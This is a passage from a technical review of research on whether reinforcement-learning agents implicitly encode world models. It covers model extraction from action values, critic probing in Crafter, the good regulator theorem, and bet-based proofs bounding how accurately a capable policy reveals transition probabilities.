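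Values for position goals can reveal velocities because the arm's velocity affects how soon it reaches a target. A push that changes only the velocity now will change the position later, so it also changes the value. An agent whose values ignore velocity can't accurately value position goals several steps ahead.

In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The model recovered from an agent trained on four positions had an error of 0.0067, and planning with it again generalized to new tasks, including reaching a chosen speed. A second agent, trained on four velocities, produced almost the same model. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

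Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But it also means the two models share most of their mistakes, and these mistakes may come from the extraction. The same kind of small network represented both models, and it may have been unable to fit some part of the car's motion.

The researchers also trained ten Reacher agents at each of 42 network sizes. Agents that earned more reward yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between an agent's reward and the success of planning in its extracted model was 0.95. Network size could explain both results, because a larger network can fit values more closely, which would improve both the agent's choice of actions and the model that an observer can extract. The correlations therefore don't show that the agents performed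 better because they had better models.

### Information the agent does not use

These results are strong evidence for the recovery claim, at least for agents of this kind. They don't support the accuracy claim, because no part of a Reacher agent outputs the arm's next state. The agent compares its available actions and picks the one with the highest value. Letcher and colleagues call the ability to pursue a velocity goal a hidden capability of the agent, but the agent couldn't do this itself. They had to extract a model and train a new policy, and much of that work happened outside the agent.

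The observer must also give P-learning the reward function for every goal, the discount factor and the policies. In some experiments, the observer also had to specify that each action had one outcome, or which cells were within reach. An agent might have all the necessary values but no procedure for combining them into a prediction.

The extracted models are evidence that the agent has learned something if they match the real environment, as they did in Reacher. Finding a unique model is not enough. Letcher and colleagues prove that with enough goals, almost any set of action values has a single best-fitting model, however inaccurate the values are. An untrained network would therefore normally yield a unique model too, though that model might contain negative probabilities.

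Extraction is mainly useful for inspecting or repurposing an existing agent. Letcher and colleagues say in the early draft that anyone who only needs a world model and can interact with the environment would do better to train one directly.

### Agents that keep no action values

The theorems don't cover partially observed environments or agents without action values, so they don't apply to most of the policy-gradient agents in the experiments with missing observations. The cart-pole agents of Freeman and colleagues learned no values of any kind, so there is no action-value function Q to put into the equation.

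Many policy-gradient agents learn state values as a baseline, but these contain less information than action values. In the building with the lift, every room other than the goal has a value of 1 whichever goal the robot pursues, because the robot always walks. Those values would be the same if the lift always went to C, so we can't work out from them where the lift goes, however many goals we use.

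In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined what such values contain. They used PPO to train an agent to play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent earned 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements in an episode, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell. They then edited individual features of a game state and observed how the critic, the network that estimates state values, responded.

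A player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of tests, the critic assigned a higher value to a state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe than to versions with only one or neither. It ranked iron with a stone pickaxe highest in 87.7% of tests, and a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3%. In 82% of tests, nearby water raised the value most when the agent was thirsty and in poor health.

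Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has formed a world model. It has learned which combinations of things lead to reward, which reflect some of the game's rules. But a network could rank the states correctly by learning that a diamond and an iron pickaxe together usually mean a point is coming, without representing what the screen will show after any action. The critic also relied on a shortcut. In 89.1% of tests, giving the agent an inventory from late in the game lowered the estimated value, apparently because a full inventory usually means that few achievements remain.

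The critic is also unnecessary once training ends, since a PPO agent chooses actions with its policy alone. If someone deletes the critic, an observer has only the policy to work from. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be enough to recover the dynamics, but their error bound is trivial for agents that can pursue only one-step goals.

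## Proofs that a capable policy encodes how its environment works

The claim that good behaviour is enough to reveal a model goes back to cybernetics, an older study of control in machines and animals.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. If the title is right, any agent that controls its environment well has a model of it.

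Richens and colleagues argue that the proof establishes much less. In their reading, it shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment (a measure of how uncertain the environment's state is) must have a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as a model, with the actions representing the states.

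However, the policy can be constant. A corridor robot that presses right in every cell ends up in cell 5 wherever it starts, so there is eventually almost no uncertainty about its position. Its policy is deterministic, so it would count as a model of the corridor, even though the robot's actions don't distinguish one cell from another. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports similar criticism, that the theorem defines "model" and "goodness" loosely and that its proof doesn't clearly establish the main claim.

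*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a more modest result, that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer can choose a different interpretation with a simpler model, and the environment in the theorem need not be the true one. Being able to interpret an agent this way is therefore poor evidence that it has learned any dynamics.

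### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming more about the agent. It must do well at many goals in the same environment, and it receives the current goal as an input.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each specifying states the agent must reach or actions it must take now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest alternative.

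An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy would achieve some goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must observe the state fully. Richens and colleagues also assume that its policy is deterministic. They prove that the policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

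|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The theorem sets no conditions on the agent's training or architecture.

### Reading a probability from a bet

The proof works by offering the agent bets. In the three-room building, the old lift takes the delivery robot from room A to room B with probability 0.3. The robot never rode the lift by choice, but the goals in the proof require riding it.

Suppose the robot has to ride the lift from room A ten times, returning to A after each ride. Before the first ride, it must choose between two opening actions. One commits it to at most k of the ten rides ending in B, and the other to more than k. Since the robot can always get back to A, its chance of success after that depends only on the lift.

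| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 4 |

An optimal robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 3. Dividing 3 by the ten rides gives an estimated probability of 0.3. With only ten rides the estimate is rough, since the robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. The observer doesn't have to watch any rides, because the robot's first action already shows its choice.

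A robot with a positive failure rate may switch in the wrong place. If it chose "at most 2", it would succeed 38% of the time instead of 62%, a relative shortfall of 38%. This mistake is possible when δ is 0.4 but not when it is 0.1. More rides make the estimate more precise despite such errors.

Each ride adds two sub-goals, one for taking the lift from A and one for where it goes. The first action adds one more, so 50 rides make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is

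√[2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / (100 × 0.9)] ≈ 0.07

The observer's estimate is therefore certain to fall between 0.23 and 0.37. An agent with a failure rate of 90% would guarantee the same range at depth 901. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent able to achieve sufficiently long goals must have learned a highly accurate model, even if it often fails.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the lift went to B only 1% of the time, the bound at depth 101 would be 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent might not have learned that the lift ever goes there.

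The observer recovers the whole transition function by repeating the questions for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations. For 50 tries, an observer who halves the range of possible switching points with each question needs six questions per combination, or 12,000 in all.

### A test on agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction in a randomly generated environment of that size, where each action could lead to at most five states. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The extraction used simpler bets, such as a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

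At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked fairly well, with a mean error of 0.171 for the least experienced agents with the shallowest goals and 0.031 for the most experienced agents with goals of depth 200 or more. This suggests that an agent that performs well on average can reveal how its environment works, even if it fails badly on some goals.

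Deeper goals helped much less when the agents had little experience. With 500 steps of training, the mean error never fell below 0.155. Most of this error probably came from the agents. In 500 steps, an agent sees each state-action pair about five times on average, which is too few to estimate the probabilities well. In 10,000 steps, it sees each pair about 100 times. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error that remained.

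These agents already had an explicit model, which they had built from the recorded steps and consulted to choose each bet. The extraction used only their choices, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's model from its behaviour. It doesn't show that an agent without a separate model would learn the same information from reward.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is undefined when n is 1, because it then divides by zero. Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that no proof could supply one for agents whose every goal concerns the very next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability.

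Suppose the robot in room A has to be in room B at the next step. It walks, because walking always works. This shows that the lift is no more reliable than walking, but the lift might go to B 30% or 99% of the time. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effect. All choices are then equally good, whatever that effect is, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

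The repeated rides are informative because they give the robot a graded series of odds to compare. To tell whether two arrivals in ten rides are more likely than four, it has to know more than which action is best.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this result to the flaw in the good regulator theorem. A constant policy can be enough for immediate control, but it fails when a task requires the agent to coordinate several steps.

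### What one reward reveals

Many of the agents in the experiments above learned from a single reward and never received a list of goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) also object that the goals used by Richens and colleagues feel unnatural. They ask how much an optimal policy for one ordinary reward reveals about the environment.

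From here until the end of this subsection, n is the number of states and m the number of actions. The answer is exactly

n log₂ m bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits. An environment with n states and m actions has nm(n − 1) free parameters, or 1,900 here, and recording only whether each one was high or low could take up to 1,900 bits.

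The argument begins with an observer who knows nothing about the environment and treats all possible transition functions as equally likely. A deterministic policy without memory picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that each policy is the only optimal one in an equal share of the possible environments. For any two policies, an environment where the first is optimal becomes one where the second is optimal if the effects of their chosen actions are swapped in every state where they differ. The swap doesn't change the volume of a set of environments, so the shares are equal. Ties between policies occur only in a set of environments with zero volume.

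Learning which policy is optimal therefore leaves 1/mⁿ of the original possibilities, a gain of log₂ mⁿ bits. The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. With minor exceptions, it also holds whether the agent maximises discounted reward, total reward over a fixed time or average reward. No deterministic policy without memory could provide more information, because there are only mⁿ such policies.

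In a five-cell corridor with two actions, left and right, the policy provides 5 bits and the environment has 40 free parameters. A policy of always choosing right is as informative as any other, because an observer who knows it is optimal, but doesn't know what the actions do, learns which action is better in each cell. Still, 5 bits are far too few to determine how often the wheels slip.

An observer with some prior knowledge may learn less. For example, someone who already knows that pressing right moves the robot towards the dock learns little from seeing the robot press right. The proof also requires the policy to be exactly optimal and the agent to observe the state fully. It doesn't show how much an almost optimal policy reveals.

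The agents that Richens and colleagues study can reveal more because they accept many goals. Each choice between two first actions provides at most one bit of information, but the observer can keep giving the agent new goals and recording its choices.

### Random policies and hidden states

Richens and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can't see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to this case and to randomized policies.

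A random policy makes the agent's preferences harder to infer, so the observer looks at how often the agent chooses each side of the bet and finds where the more frequent choice changes. This works only if δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin for every bet wins half the time, which is always at least half of the best possible rate, but the observer learns nothing from its choices. For the lift, with 50 rides and a δ of 0.1, the bound rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

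Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals suffice for deterministic agents. Each goal needs only two alternatives, such as "the next three rides all end in B" and "none of the next eight do". The number of such goals the proof uses for a given transition grows only linearly with n.

More surprisingly, the bound for random policies formally carries over unchanged to hidden states, even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, suppose a robot is in a permanently dark corridor and can only press left or right. Its goal concerns the first ten times it presses right in cell 4, and it has to bet on whether more than k of those presses will take it to cell 5. An optimal robot makes its bet and then presses buttons at random for as long as necessary. It will eventually have pressed right in cell 4 ten times, without knowing when it did so or whether it won.

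Cifuentes acknowledges that this demands little of the robot. It has to reason only about its first action, and its random wandering requires no knowledge of the corridor. Wandering is optimal because the goals set no time limit, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

The theorem also depends on stating goals in terms of hidden states. If the goals referred only to what the camera shows, every outcome in this corridor would be a series of black pictures. The slip rate wouldn't affect which policy was best, so an optimal agent wouldn't need to encode it, and no observer could recover it from the agent's policy. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

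The theorem is therefore weak support for the idea that the robot in the dark must model the corridor. It covers agents that can bet correctly on events they may never observe. Most tasks reward an agent for knowing roughly where it is, which this proof doesn't require.

### Bets on observations

Nayebi instead handles hidden states by stating the tasks in terms of observations. A test consists of a fixed series of actions and a possible result, such as "press right twice, and the camera shows a 5". The agent bets for or against the result, and the actions then take place whichever way it bet.

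Suppose the robot has just seen cell 3 and the lights are sure to be on after the second press. The camera will show a 5 with probability 0.81, so a competent robot bets on a 5. But it would make the same bet if the probability were 0.6. Nayebi proves that even knowing the best bet for every test isn't always enough to determine the probabilities, by constructing two environments where the best bets are the same but the probabilities differ.

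A series of choices solves the problem. In each, the agent either bets on the test or enters a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances rising from 5% to 95% in equal steps. An optimal robot prefers the test to the first eight, so the estimated probability is 0.8. The lotteries provide the range of odds that repeated rides provided in the earlier proof, so even a one-step test can reveal a probability.

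For K lotteries and an average shortfall δ̄, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and no shortfall, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average shortfall of just 1% raises the limit to 0.15.

Nayebi also proves a version of the theorem for fully observed environments that allows random policies and requires only a low average failure rate over the questions asked. The average matters because real agents perform unevenly. This result helps explain why the extraction by Richens and colleagues worked on agents that failed some goals completely.

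Another of his theorems concerns memory. After one press from cell 3 in the dark, the robot can't be at the dock. After two, it is there with probability 0.81. The picture is black in both cases, so a robot with the same memory in both would have to bet the same way. If it always bet against being at the dock, it would always be right after one press, but after two it would be right only 19% of the time, when 81% was possible. Averaged over the two cases, it would fall 38% short, and no other way of betting would do better without a difference in memory. A robot that bets well therefore has to remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

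A count of presses would be enough, because the theorem requires the memory to distinguish histories that call for different bets but doesn't require it to contain the probabilities.

One could object that these tasks are predictions under another name. An agent that must choose correctly between a test and any lottery must, in effect, state the test's probability. The objection also has some force against the bets on lift rides, which few designers would include in training. Nayebi accepts that what an agent must encode depends on its tasks, and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that don't matter to its goals. Whether a capable agent must be able to predict then depends on whether its ordinary tasks are as demanding as these bets.

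### Agents that are good at only some things

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any real agent could satisfy the original assumptions. They consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the goal. If such a policy is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it does worse than that on some sufficiently deep goal. Keeping the failure rate at or below 90% at every depth would be enough to reveal the environment with unlimited precision, but an imperfect agent of this kind can't stay within that limit. The theorem for a fixed depth still holds, but it gives much less support to the idea that long goals eventually guarantee near-perfect accuracy.

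They propose checking an agent one transition at a time, using bets that depend only on that transition to test whether the agent is reliable there. Transitions that pass come with a guarantee of accuracy. Because the check requires the transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, it can be used to audit an agent in a known environment but not to discover how an unknown one works.

Lu and colleagues tried this in a maze with 625 states, using an agent that planned with a model built from limited random exploration. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, the agent found near-optimal routes from one to the other. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. A single failure rate for the whole maze would not have shown this difference. The models that MuZero and the apple-collecting agents learned were similarly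 uneven.

An observer who assumes that an agent is competent without checking can draw false conclusions about its environment. Suppose the delivery robot switches its bet at six rides instead of three. The observer concludes that the lift goes to B about 60% of the time. The robot's bets would be perfect in a building with such a lift, so the observer cannot detect the error from its behaviour. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent.

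Richens and colleagues point out that if one assumes only that the agent acts well according to some model of its own, their procedure returns that model, whether it is true or false. The model is guaranteed to match the real environment only if one also assumes that the agent succeeds there.

### Encoding a model and using one

Richens and colleagues' theorem supports the recovery claim for agents that meet the theorem's conditions. They define a world model as any approximation of the transition function with limited error, and they say that an agent contains one if its policy determines the approximation. They state that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside an agent.

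A lookup table can encode how an environment works without containing a forward predictor. Suppose the delivery robot's policy is a long list that gives a first action for each goal. For the ten rides, the entries for k below 3 give one action and the rest give the other. The number 0.3 isn't in the list, but an observer can calculate it by finding where the action changes and dividing by ten. The evidence about the lift is spread over many entries, and no entry gives the next room for a given room and action.

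Such a table would be impossibly large if it covered every goal, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. This is a good reason to expect a real agent to work out its answers from something more compact, perhaps including an estimate of where the lift goes. But the proof uses only a small set of goals. For 20 states, 5 actions and bets on 50 tries, the table would need about 100,000 entries, which fit easily in a computer's memory. An agent could therefore meet the proof's requirements without anything resembling a simulator.

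A short program could turn the table into a forward predictor by putting the questions to the policy, finding the switching points and converting them into probabilities. The program would need less information than P-learning. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent includes such a program or runs it before acting, so the accuracy claim doesn't follow.

The theorem also doesn't settle the training claim. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents and that this favours architectures with an explicit model. The first conclusion is true in the sense that no agent can meet their conditions without acquiring information about how its environment works, but an agent could still acquire that information through a model-free method. Whether it would do so faster with a separate model trained to predict is an engineering question that the proof doesn't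 resolve.

Even the exact transition function isn't enough to answer some causal questions. Suppose the corridor robot presses right and slips. The transition function gives a 10% chance of slipping for either button, but it doesn't determine whether the robot would also have slipped at that moment if it had pressed left. Nayebi proves that no observer can generally recover such answers from the transition function, even if the agent was optimal on every bet.

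To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look at how it produces its actions, as they did by editing the Sokoban agents' plans. Querying the policy works even when nobody can inspect the activations, but as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it can underestimate what an agent has learned. An agent might encode the dynamics correctly but plan badly, in which case a probe could find information that can't be inferred from the agent's choices.
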